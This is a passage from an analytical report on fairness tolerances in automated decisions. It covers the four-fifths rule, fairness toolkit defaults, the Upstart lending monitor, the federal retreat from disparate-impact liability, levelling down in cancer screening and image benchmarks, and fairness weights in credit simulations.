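Wu and colleagues apply the idea of a tolerance to false negative rates. Their objective, including the term for false positives, can be written as:

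minimise the sum over groups of W × (α × FNR + β × FPR), subject to |FNR(group i) − FNR(group j)| ≤ τ

W is a group's share of the population, and α and β are the costs of a false negative and a false positive. The shorter objective printed where the tolerance is introduced leaves out the false positive term. An operator shouldn't copy that version, because a system that gave everyone a positive result would have no false negatives in any group and so would be optimal under it.

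The constraint also does not limit false positives. The welfare office in the first section missed 25% of errors in both groups, so it would pass even with τ set to zero, although it wrongly flagged 33.3% of error-free applicants in group A and 12.5% in group B.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for allowing some slack, feasibility and accuracy. Slack helps with feasibility because an operator can raise τ until some model meets the constraint. Approving everyone always achieves exact parity on a single metric, but useful models may not be able to reach it. If seven people in one group would repay and five in another would, the two groups can share a wrongful refusal rate of only 0% or 100%, unless the lender decides some cases at random. The rising costs in the table above support the accuracy reason.

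They also raise a serious objection to their own proposal. In lending, a false negative means refusing someone who would have repaid. If Black applicants already suffer more wrongful refusals than white applicants, a tolerance of 5% may leave their wrongful refusal rate five points higher. If the lender instead makes their rate five points lower than everyone else's, this is a form of affirmative action, which is legally contentious in the United States.

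The result from Zeng and colleagues strengthens the objection. The constraint allows equal gaps in either direction, but the most accurate model that meets it narrows the existing gap only as far as the limit, so the remaining gap still disadvantages the group that was worse off to begin with. An operator could instead allow a gap of one point against the disadvantaged group and five points in its favour, but it would then have to name that group in advance and defend the choice in court.

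### Several constraints at once

Tolerances also let a system meet several metrics that conflict when they have to match exactly. Bell and colleagues found that this was often possible. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, measured what it costs. They trained models on the COMPAS data and on US census data about income, then adjusted the outputs to keep four gaps within five points. The adjustment sets separate thresholds for each group and changes some decisions at random. The figures are averages over 50 runs, before and after:

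| | COMPAS, two groups | Income, two groups | Income, five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rate | 28 → 5 points | 17 → 5 points | 25 → 5 points |
| Gap in false negative rate | 27 → 3 points | 14 → 5 points | 24 → 5 points |
| Gap in false positive rate | 19 → 5 points | 8 → 2 points | 9 → 3 points |
| Gap in false discovery rate | 7 → 7 points | 5 → 5 points | 23 → 7 points |
| Gap in false omission rate (no limit) | 3 → 15 points | 6 → 14 points | 8 → 23 points |
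| Accuracy | 68% → 61% | 79% → 75% | 79% → 69% |

Most of the constrained gaps were at or near five points, as the theory predicts. Two averaged seven points. Jiang and Dobriban still counted these as meeting the limit because they allowed a margin of two standard deviations. On the COMPAS data that margin was eight points, larger than the limit.

The false omission rate is the share of unselected people who should have been selected. None of the three experiments constrained this rate, and the gap in it between groups grew in all of them. The gap almost tripled for the five income groups, so a negative prediction became much less reliable for some groups than for others.

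Using only one constraint reduced accuracy much less. A rival method that limited only the gap in selection rates cut that gap to six points on both the COMPAS data and the five income groups, losing about one point of accuracy each time. But the gap in false discovery rates rose to 15 points on the COMPAS data and 35 points on the income groups.

Jiang and Dobriban next tried to limit the false omission gap together with the false negative and false discovery gaps. They often found no solution at five points, so they raised all three limits to 10. For the five income groups, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. The gap in selection rates, which they had stopped constraining, doubled from 24 to 48 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 9 to 57. Even at 10 points, their software had to loosen the limits slightly in 66% of runs.

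The method only adjusts the outputs of one existing model, so a model that predicted better might meet the same limits with less loss of performance. A better adjustment of the same model would help little, because the best possible result, which Jiang and Dobriban calculated using the test data itself, was no more than about a point better. Meeting four constraints can therefore reduce performance far more than meeting one, and it may also produce a large gap on a fifth metric.

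### Exact parity or slack

The main argument for exact parity is that the worse-off group bears any gap the tolerance permits. With a tolerance of five points, that group can be left five points behind for as long as the system runs, and a model optimized for accuracy will use the full five. A limit of zero is also harder to negotiate, because once an operator has accepted some gap, it is difficult to explain why five points is acceptable and six is not.

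Even a perfectly even-handed system will show a gap between groups in almost any sample, so an operator that promised exact parity would fail nearly every test or have to allow for error anyway. Closing the last few points of a gap also tends to reduce accuracy the most. Exact parity on several metrics at once is usually impossible when base rates differ. Operators can also reach parity by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for anyone.

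Slack therefore seems unavoidable, but operators tend to combine two kinds in one number. Some of it covers measurement error and should shrink as data accumulate. The rest is inequality the operator has decided to accept, which more data cannot justify. Even a 10-point gap could be chance with 50 people per group, but with 5,000 per group the margin of error is about two points. If a lender measures a five-point gap in groups that large, chance can explain at most part of it. The lender should have to show what closing the remaining gap would cost and who is currently harmed by it.

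## Where tolerance figures come from

Many operators borrow a tolerance figure instead of weighing those costs and harms themselves. The most popular is four-fifths, which US agencies adopted in the 1970s to help decide which employers to question.

### The four-fifths rule

The rule grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements kept out more Black applicants than white ones, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a practice that looks neutral does more harm to one group and the employer can't justify it.

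California's employment regulator published the 80% figure in 1972 to help officials quickly spot practices worth questioning. It was a compromise between advisers who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. Four federal agencies adopted it in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

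A low ratio did not mean that the employer had broken the law. It meant that the employer had to validate the procedure, by showing with evidence that it measured something the job required. The Guidelines also limit the rule in several ways:

- A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.
- A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has brought in unusual applicants.
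- The rule covers race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability.
- The agencies normally look at the whole selection process first. The employer in the previous section whose three stages each had a ratio of 0.8 would therefore fail, because its overall ratio was 0.51.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a good overall result does not excuse a discriminatory stage in a selection process. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC applied these rules to hiring software, called the four-fifths threshold a rule of thumb, and warned employers that meeting it might not be enough. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025.

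### From rule of thumb to software metric

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues published a formula that divides one group's rate of good outcomes by another's and compares the result with 0.8. They called it "disparate impact", and the name stuck. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists had mistaken a regulator's shortcut for the legal test. They trace four changes between the rule and the formula:

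1. The agencies generally treated a low ratio as evidence. The formula treats it as the definition.
2. The agencies wrote the rule for employment decisions. The formula covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome.
3. The rule looks at each racial or ethnic group separately. The formula has room for only two groups, so users may have to merge all minorities into one.
4. The rule compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate. The formula compares the minority with the majority.

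The last change can hide a disparity completely. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 50% of a minority, the formula gives 1.67 and finds nothing wrong. Under the Guidelines, the majority's rate is only 60% of the highest, which is evidence of adverse impact. Watkins and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio in both directions, so that anything outside the range 0.8 to 1.25 fails. (Their printed formula has an upper limit of 1/(1 − τ), which would be 5. The correct limit is 1/τ.)

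The formula also leaves out most of what a court considers. A plaintiff who claims that a fire department in Brooklyn hires too few women must choose whether to compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York. The plaintiff also needs a suitable statistical test and evidence that a particular practice caused the gap, and the employer can still defend the practice as necessary. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, so a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plaintiff to win.

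Watkins and colleagues are right about the law but less convincing about the harm, because they infer that users will make false legal claims and give no example of one who did. Two of the three also worked for Parity, an AI compliance company. A defender of the formula could reply that nobody has to treat it as law. A bank could use a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, much as the EEOC did. That defence fails if the software labels a ratio of 0.81 as fair.

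### Defaults in fairness software

Some software suggests a tolerance figure. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested 80%. The documentation of a commercial monitoring tool, Fiddler's *Fairness*, uses the same figure.

| Tool | Suggested limit | How the tool applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 0.8 to 1.25 | To several metrics, including false positive rates |
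| AIF360 | 0.8 to 1.25 | To selection rates, in a tutorial on medical spending |
| Audit-AI | 0.8 | To the lowest and highest pass rates |
| FairPlay | 0.8 and 0.9 | To mortgage approvals, in three bands |
| Fiddler | 0.8 | To the lowest ratio between any two subgroups |
| Fairlearn | None | Leaves the choice to the user |

Audit-AI came from pymetrics, the hiring vendor whose recommendations Bommasani and colleagues later studied. Its instructions wrongly described 0.8 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Aequitas stretched the rule furthest by using it to "pass" error rates, which the Guidelines never mention. Fiddler's approach is strict, but it mostly measures noise when subgroups are small. If a lender approves half of applicants regardless of subgroup, and an analyst compares ten subgroups of 50 people each, the lowest of the 45 pairwise ratios will almost always fall below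 0.8 by chance.

Fairlearn has no recommended limit for judging a model, but its training tools are set by default to keep each group within one percentage point of the overall rate. A user could therefore train a model to a very strict tolerance without having chosen it.

There is little evidence on whether users change these settings. Watkins and colleagues cite one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, then looked in AIF360 and adopted its 80% threshold. This single anecdote suggests that users may just look elsewhere if a toolkit doesn't provide a threshold. The four open-source toolkits in the survey had more than 600,000 downloads in total, but download counts don't measure how people used the toolkits.

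### Colorado's five points

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a tolerance of its own. A state law of 2021 addresses unfair discrimination by insurers on grounds that include race, religion, sex and disability. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) describes the resulting draft, which the regulator released that September for life insurers that use outside data or predictive models. The approval test in the Colorado Division of Insurance draft has four steps:

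1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address, using an extension of the BISG method.
2. It runs a regression to see whether approval rates for Hispanic, Black or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants differ significantly from the rest, with a p-value below 0.05. If they don't, it can stop.
3. If they do, it checks whether the difference is at least five percentage points. If not, it can stop.
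4. If the difference is five points or more, it has to do further testing.

Troutman (2023) explains that insurers would also have tested for significant differences in the premium per $1,000 of cover.

Like the four-fifths rule, the five-point threshold sets when an insurer must investigate further, not when it has broken the law. The draft at least tests the size of a gap separately from its statistical significance. But an insurer can stop after passing either test, so one with little data could stop at step 2 because a large gap wasn't statistically significant. An insurer that turned down 2% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants would pass at step 3 because the gap is only four points. The tests also don't cover sex, religion or disability.

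Insurers have not had to use the tests. The Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing any such testing in their 2024 reports because it had not yet adopted the rules (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*). It later gave car and health insurers the same waiver, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

### Upstart and the search for alternatives

Other tolerances are negotiated, such as the limits that Meta agreed with the US government for housing advertisements, which a later section covers. The online lending company Upstart negotiated a procedure with its critics, but they never agreed on the most important number.

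Upstart uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. In December 2020 it signed an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) and the Student Borrower Protection Center. They appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor and asked it whether Upstart's model had an adverse impact on any protected group. If it did, the firm was also to determine whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would reduce the disparity while remaining as predictive.

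In its second report, Relman Colfax found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor had not adjusted for creditworthiness and stressed that the gap alone did not show a violation, but under its method such a gap triggered a search for alternatives.

Developers usually search for a model with smaller disparities by training many versions, for instance by leaving out some inputs or penalizing disparities, and comparing the accuracy and disparity of each. By September 2022 Relman Colfax, which was monitoring Upstart's model, had found an alternative that it thought would probably have worked. But Upstart had updated the model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax could only recommend running the same search on the new version.

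The final report came out in March 2024. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024), the monitor found no sign that any input was a close proxy for a protected attribute and no disparity in pricing, but it did find a disparity in approvals. Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations but declined to adopt an alternative model, which it said would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate.

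The disagreement was about how much accuracy a lender must give up. Suppose a lender tests three alternatives, all of which approve the same number of people as its current model. These figures are invented:

| | Borrowers who default | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5.0% | 12 points |
| Alternative 1 | 5.1% | 9 points |
| Alternative 2 | 5.4% | 6 points |
| Alternative 3 | 6.2% | 2 points |

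A lender that refuses to lose any accuracy will keep its current model. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to allow for uncertainty about any model's future performance. In a simple version, an alternative qualifies if its default rate is within the current model's margin of error. With 20,000 borrowers in the test, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points, so the lender would have to adopt Alternative 1.

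Upstart instead offered its own alternative model, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. According to Relman Colfax, the parties ended at an impasse over the method.

The monitor had the stronger argument on one point. If any measured loss of accuracy rules out an alternative, searching for one is nearly pointless, because developers usually pick the current model for its accuracy. The result from Zeng and colleagues also suggests that closing the first few points of a gap reduces accuracy the least, so many lenders should be able to find something like Alternative 1.

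But a margin of error depends on sample size, which makes it a strange measure of what a business can afford. With only 5,000 borrowers in the test, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and the lender would have to accept Alternative 2 even though its costs had not changed. Small losses could also add up over several updates. And lenders see repayments only from people they approved, so they have to guess how the newly approved would behave. A fixed limit on extra defaults would not depend on sample size, but someone would have to choose it.

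This kind of search therefore still needs a tolerance for how much accuracy can be lost. That tolerance doesn't limit the gap that remains between the groups, which is nine points for Alternative 1.

### The federal retreat

Legal pressure to run such searches has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The order directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Dorsey (2025) reports that in September the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact.

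The agencies then started removing the rules themselves:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Labor Department (HR Dive), the health department (LeadingAge) and the Education Department (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)) did the same in 2026.
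- In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own rule and leave the matter to the courts, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) reported.
- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact in lending, due to take effect in July (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026)).

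On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC scheduled its own repeal for November, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that it had sent the plan to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published the repeal by early December.

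The commission also wants to stop collecting the data that can reveal a gap. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

### The arguments on each side

Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit if it kept the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination. Justice Scalia, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), warned that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

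The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on somebody, so employers can protect themselves only by watching their racial numbers. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC leaders published in July. They point out that since 1964 the statute has also banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. No other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and the majority in *Ricci* had already explained how the statute's two halves fit together. The former leaders also say that the Justice Department has no evidence that employers feel forced to make decisions based on race.

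Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law's test of whether a tool measures what the job requires is also the right one for software. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.

A test of intent works poorly for software because a model has no motive and its developers may not know which patterns it has learned. Presuming that selection procedures are job-related would also excuse almost any model with some predictive power, which is the problem Wachter saw in testing for relevance.

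The supporters' worry also has some basis, at least for some mitigations. An employer that sets a separate operating threshold for each race is plainly making decisions by race. Searching for a less discriminatory model is different, because the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral step discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer that picked Alternative 1 because it narrowed the gap could face a claim from white applicants.

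### What liability remains

The executive order and the agencies' rules did not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case still has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative with less impact. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks that the alternative must be "equally effective", but those words are not in this part of the statute. If courts also read that requirement into lending law, it would favour Upstart in its dispute.

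| Law | Federal enforcement | Remaining liability |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | The EEOC has closed its disparate-impact cases | Workers can still sue |
| Fair Housing Act | The housing department proposed to repeal its rule | The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB no longer uses disparate impact | Courts would have to decide whether the statute allows it |
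| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Several departments have removed it from their rules | Very little, since private plaintiffs lost the right to bring such claims in 2001 |

The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and judges are free to reject it. Repealing the Guidelines could hurt some employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that employers would still have to prove business necessity in court, but would lose the official method for doing so.

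State law may now matter more than federal law for many operators. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that still have strict rules for lenders. State and local agencies can also bring employment cases under their own laws, so a national employer or lender that stopped testing for disparities would still face legal risk. That risk could shrink if courts found that federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, a question the executive order also told the Attorney General to examine.

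## Closing a gap by making people worse off

A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups but doesn't require the system to treat any of them well. An operator can therefore meet it by making results worse for the better-off group without helping anyone, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down.

Suppose a hospital uses software to flag scans that may show cancer. It compares groups by true positive rate, the share of patients with cancer whose scans the software flags. The rate is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and the tolerance is five percentage points. With 100 cancer patients in each group, the hospital could pass in any of four ways:

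| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Cancers found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 160 |
| Raise B's rate | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 175 |
| Lower A's rate | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 145 |
| Move both towards each other | 82% | 77% | 5 points | 159 |
| Lower both | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 125 |

All four changes satisfy the constraint, though the best leads to 50 more cancers being found than the worst. A stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because the gap is zero whether the rate is 70% in both groups or 90% in both.

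### Why training often lowers the higher rate

Engineers could raise group B's rate by improving the model, for example with more scans from that group. But this costs money, and a training run uses only the data it starts with. The alternative is to lower B's operating threshold, so that the software flags more scans, including more healthy ones. If the hospital had originally set its thresholds to minimise total errors, the two simplest changes might have these effects (the numbers are invented):

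- Raising B's rate from 70% to 85% means 15 fewer missed cancers and 60 more false alarms, or 45 more errors overall.
- Lowering A's rate from 90% to 75% means 15 more missed cancers and 12 fewer false alarms, or three more errors overall.

Raising group B's detection rate adds more false alarms than it finds cancers, because the cancers still missed are in scans that look mostly healthy. Lowering group A's rate adds few errors overall, since the scans no longer flagged were about as likely to be healthy as cancerous, and the avoided false alarms nearly offset the missed cancers. A training method that counts every error equally will therefore close most of the gap by missing more cancers in group A.

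The ranking reverses if a missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms. Raising B's rate then improves the overall outcome, and lowering A's makes it much worse. A hospital that used those weights would have flagged more scans in both groups from the start. Part of the problem is therefore an objective that gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary second test, which Wu and colleagues warned against.

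### The case for minimum levels

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down follows from how researchers usually define fairness. Cancer screening is one of their examples, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers usually define fairness as a small gap between groups, then try to keep as much accuracy as they can.
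2. The size of a gap says nothing about how good the results are, so a gap can close because every group does worse.
3. A method that maximises accuracy has no reason to avoid this, and it will often be the cheapest solution.
4. In a setting like cancer screening, the lost performance means real harm to patients.
5. Levelling down might sometimes be justified, but only by evidence about who loses and what anyone gains.
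6. Researchers in the field don't currently collect or report that evidence, so they shouldn't accept levelling down by default.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down when they tested methods from the Fairlearn and AIF360 toolkits. Ordinary tools can therefore cause it, but the tests don't show how often it happens in deployed systems. Similarly, Narla's adjusted loan model predicted many more defaults in every income group.

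Mittelstadt and colleagues also list non-material harms, including stigma and a loss of solidarity. In a well-known legal example, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools in the 1960s instead of desegregating them. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1971 because the closure applied to everyone. The closure eliminated the gap in access, but few Black residents can have felt that the city was treating them as equals.

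Their proposed remedy is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group instead of a limit on the gap:

maximise accuracy subject to TPR(group i) ≥ k for every group i

TPR is the true positive rate and k is the floor. If the hospital sets k at 85%, it has to find more cancers in group B, and making the software worse for group A doesn't help it pass. This lowers accuracy, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, the hospital would make 45 more errors instead of three.

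A floor is a better constraint than a gap limit for this hospital, but someone still has to choose k. The current system, with its 20-point gap, would meet a floor of 70%. Software that flagged every scan would meet any floor, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. A floor also protects only the groups on the list. An operator that also cares about relative treatment can combine a floor of 85% with a five-point gap limit, which rules out every option in the table except raising B's rate.

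### Can a smaller gap be worth having for its own sake?

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit uses the term "telic egalitarians" for people who think it is in itself bad if some are worse off than others. On their view, lowering group A's detection rate to 75% makes things better in one respect, because it reduces inequality. The levelling-down objection, which Parfit made famous, is that a change cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.

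Most egalitarians think some losses in well-being are too large to accept for the sake of equality. Parfit compares three populations, using numbers for how well off people are. In the first, everyone is at 150; in the second, half are at 199 and half at 200; in the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Someone who values both equality and well-being would probably rank the second best and the third worst. Parfit adds that such a person has no principled way to decide how much equality is worth, and choosing a fairness tolerance involves the same difficulty.

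The philosopher Larry Temkin defends telic egalitarianism in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He says it would not be better to blind everyone, but he still holds that equality has some value: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some" (quoted in a hostile Mises Wire article). He thinks the objection gets its force from the assumption that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. That assumption is open to doubt, because many people think it is bad if a murderer lives happily ever after on a remote island, even though the murderer's happiness makes nobody worse off.

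Even if Temkin is right, his defence may not help fairness metrics. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen imagines a hospital system that diagnoses tumours with 99% accuracy for the majority and 95% for a minority. If nobody can improve the minority's figure, the only way to equalise accuracy is to misdiagnose more of the majority, and Thomsen sees no reason at all to do this. An egalitarian could reply that narrowing the gap still has some value, but Thomsen points out that egalitarians care about how people's whole lives go, and diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to that. If the software worked better for a group that was poorer and sicker overall, equalising accuracy could require making that group's diagnoses worse. Doing so would still satisfy a limit on the accuracy gap, because the limit applies in the same way whichever group has the higher accuracy.

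Parfit also describes deontic egalitarians, who object to how an inequality came about, not to the inequality itself. They do not consider an unavoidable inequality unjust, so on their view a hospital that had done all it could for group B would have no reason to harm group A. If the hospital had neglected to collect scans from group B, they could call that neglect unjust, but missing more cancers in group A would not correct it.

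The best argument for reducing what the better-off have concerns positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. In an abstract posted in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that levelling these goods down can improve some people's absolute position. For instance, if fewer rich children have private tutors, a poor child with unchanged grades has a better chance of a university place. Brighouse and Swift also point out that education has value besides its competitive value, and that an unequal distribution can leave people better off overall.

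In some automated decisions, people compete for a fixed number of places. Thomsen describes a university that admits the 100 applicants its software ranks highest. Changing the software can change who is rejected but not how many, so ranking one group lower helps another. This is redistribution rather than levelling down in the strict sense, and a rule that no group may do worse would block it. Cancer diagnosis is different, because missing a tumour in group A does not help anyone in group B.

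### A benchmark for fairness without harm

For tasks such as diagnosis, researchers can test whether a mitigation makes any group worse off than ordinary training does. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 methods this way on seven image datasets. Four contain photographs of people and two contain pictures of skin conditions. The seventh, Waterbirds, uses the background behind a bird in place of a demographic group.

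For each dataset, the researchers first tuned an ordinary model carefully, choosing the version that came closest to the best performance they had seen for each group. They then tuned every mitigation method separately. Where possible, they picked a version that improved results for both groups on validation data, meaning images set aside for comparing models. Finally, they checked the chosen versions on a separate set of test images. One method could not handle one dataset, which left 90 results:

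| Change from the ordinary model | Results |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| Worse-off group gained, better-off group lost | 9 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
| Better-off group gained, worse-off group lost | 13 |

Performance fell for at least one group in 61 of the 90 results, and for both groups in 43%, even though the researchers were trying to avoid this. Many of the changes were smaller than one percentage point, so some results probably fell in one row rather than another by chance.

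Only RandAugment improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. It randomly distorts the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, to give the model more varied examples, and is not a fairness method. FSCL was next best, improving results for both groups on four datasets. It trains a model to represent images with the same correct answer similarly, whatever group the person belongs to. GapReg, which penalises gaps directly during training, never improved results for both groups and made both worse off on five datasets. FIS, a sampling method, also never improved results for both groups and made both worse off on six.

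GapReg's result on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a clear case of levelling down. The model had to recognise wavy hair, and the researchers compared its results for men and women. GapReg cut the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points and improved the scores for equal selection rates and equalised odds much more. But accuracy fell from about 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-off group and from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-off one.

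Judging by the gap can also count against a method that harms neither group. RandAugment slightly widened the performance gap on five of the seven datasets, although neither group's performance fell. On FairFace, for example, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 66.3% to 67.7%, but the gap also rose, from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Tan and colleagues credit the method with consistent gains in parity, but their figures support this only for some metrics.

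Testing before deployment can also be falsely reassuring. DFR, which retrains the last layer of a model, looked harmless on the validation data for all seven datasets, but on the test images it improved both groups for only two of them.

The benchmark also covered large vision-language models (LVLMs), which answer questions about images, though the versions tested date from 2024 and 2025. Larger models were usually more accurate, but they did not reliably have smaller gaps between groups. From the smallest version of LLaVA-1.6 to the largest, average accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 66.1% to 66.9%, while the gap almost doubled, from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

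These results may not carry over to lending or welfare, because distorting an applicant's income is not as harmless as rotating a photograph, which still shows the same face. A later section covers evidence from a deployed system, including a measured fall in the reach of Meta's housing advertisements.

### How a fairness weight moves the thresholds

Instead of fixing a tolerance, an operator can give fairness a weight and let the software find the best compromise. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender that minimises:

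(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. The lender sets a separate threshold for each group, and the results depend on how it defines unfairness. Under the egalitarian definition, unfairness is the gap between the groups' refusal rates. Under the Rawlsian definition, named after the philosopher John Rawls, it is the refusal rate of whichever group fares worse.

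Suppose a lender refuses 20% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Egalitarian unfairness, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points. Rawlsian unfairness, the rate for the worse-off group, is 50%. If the lender levels down by refusing 30% of white applicants instead, egalitarian unfairness falls to 20 points, but Rawlsian unfairness stays at 50%.

Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, as the weight rises, the egalitarian definition never raises the disadvantaged group's threshold and never lowers the advantaged group's, while the Rawlsian definition never raises either group's threshold. In a simulation based on US credit scores, both definitions made it easier for Black applicants to get a loan. The threshold for white applicants stayed near 600 under the Rawlsian definition but rose to 700 under the egalitarian one when the weight was close to 0.4.

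### When a higher weight improves later results

Lending also changes people's credit scores, so a policy that looks costly today may cost the lender less when borrowers apply again. In the main simulation, the lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses five on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. An applicant's score rises by 75 points after repayment, falls by 150 after a default and falls by 50 after a refusal.

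Lending to an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying loses 0.08 units on average. If repaying raises that chance to 90% (an invented figure), the next loan earns 0.4 units on average. A borrower who defaults falls below the threshold and doesn't get another loan. The expected gain in the second round is therefore 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33 units, far more than the initial loss.

Valdrighi and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Under the Rawlsian definition, a weight at or near zero is a mistake if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Some higher weight then does at least as well on both the lender's later loss and later fairness, and better on one of them. If the lender counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, the proof also requires that a refusal doesn't lower scores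 more than a default does. Otherwise, refusals could make applicants less creditworthy, so that they no longer count as wrongly refused and the policy looks fairer.

The egalitarian definition also requires that the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group exceed its loss from turning away creditworthy people in the advantaged group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other. The simulation did not meet the condition on the lender's gain. White applicants made up 88% of the data, so the lender's later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

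Under the Rawlsian definition, the lowest weight worth considering depended on how much repayment helped borrowers:

| Points gained by repaying | Lowest weight worth considering | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change in any of the three cases.

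This is a stronger case for helping the worse-off group than a static comparison provides, but it depends on a simple model of one round of score changes. The comparison covers only the results after those changes, so the lender must also be able to absorb the initial losses. Many lenders could not legally set separate thresholds by race.

The applicants may not benefit either. If repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds. If repaying adds only 37.5 points, that threshold rises to 80%, just under the lender's break-even point.

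Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score but default still lowers it by 150 points. In this case, a small weight on fairness improved the lender's later accuracy, because more Black borrowers had defaulted and the software could now correctly reject them.

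## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

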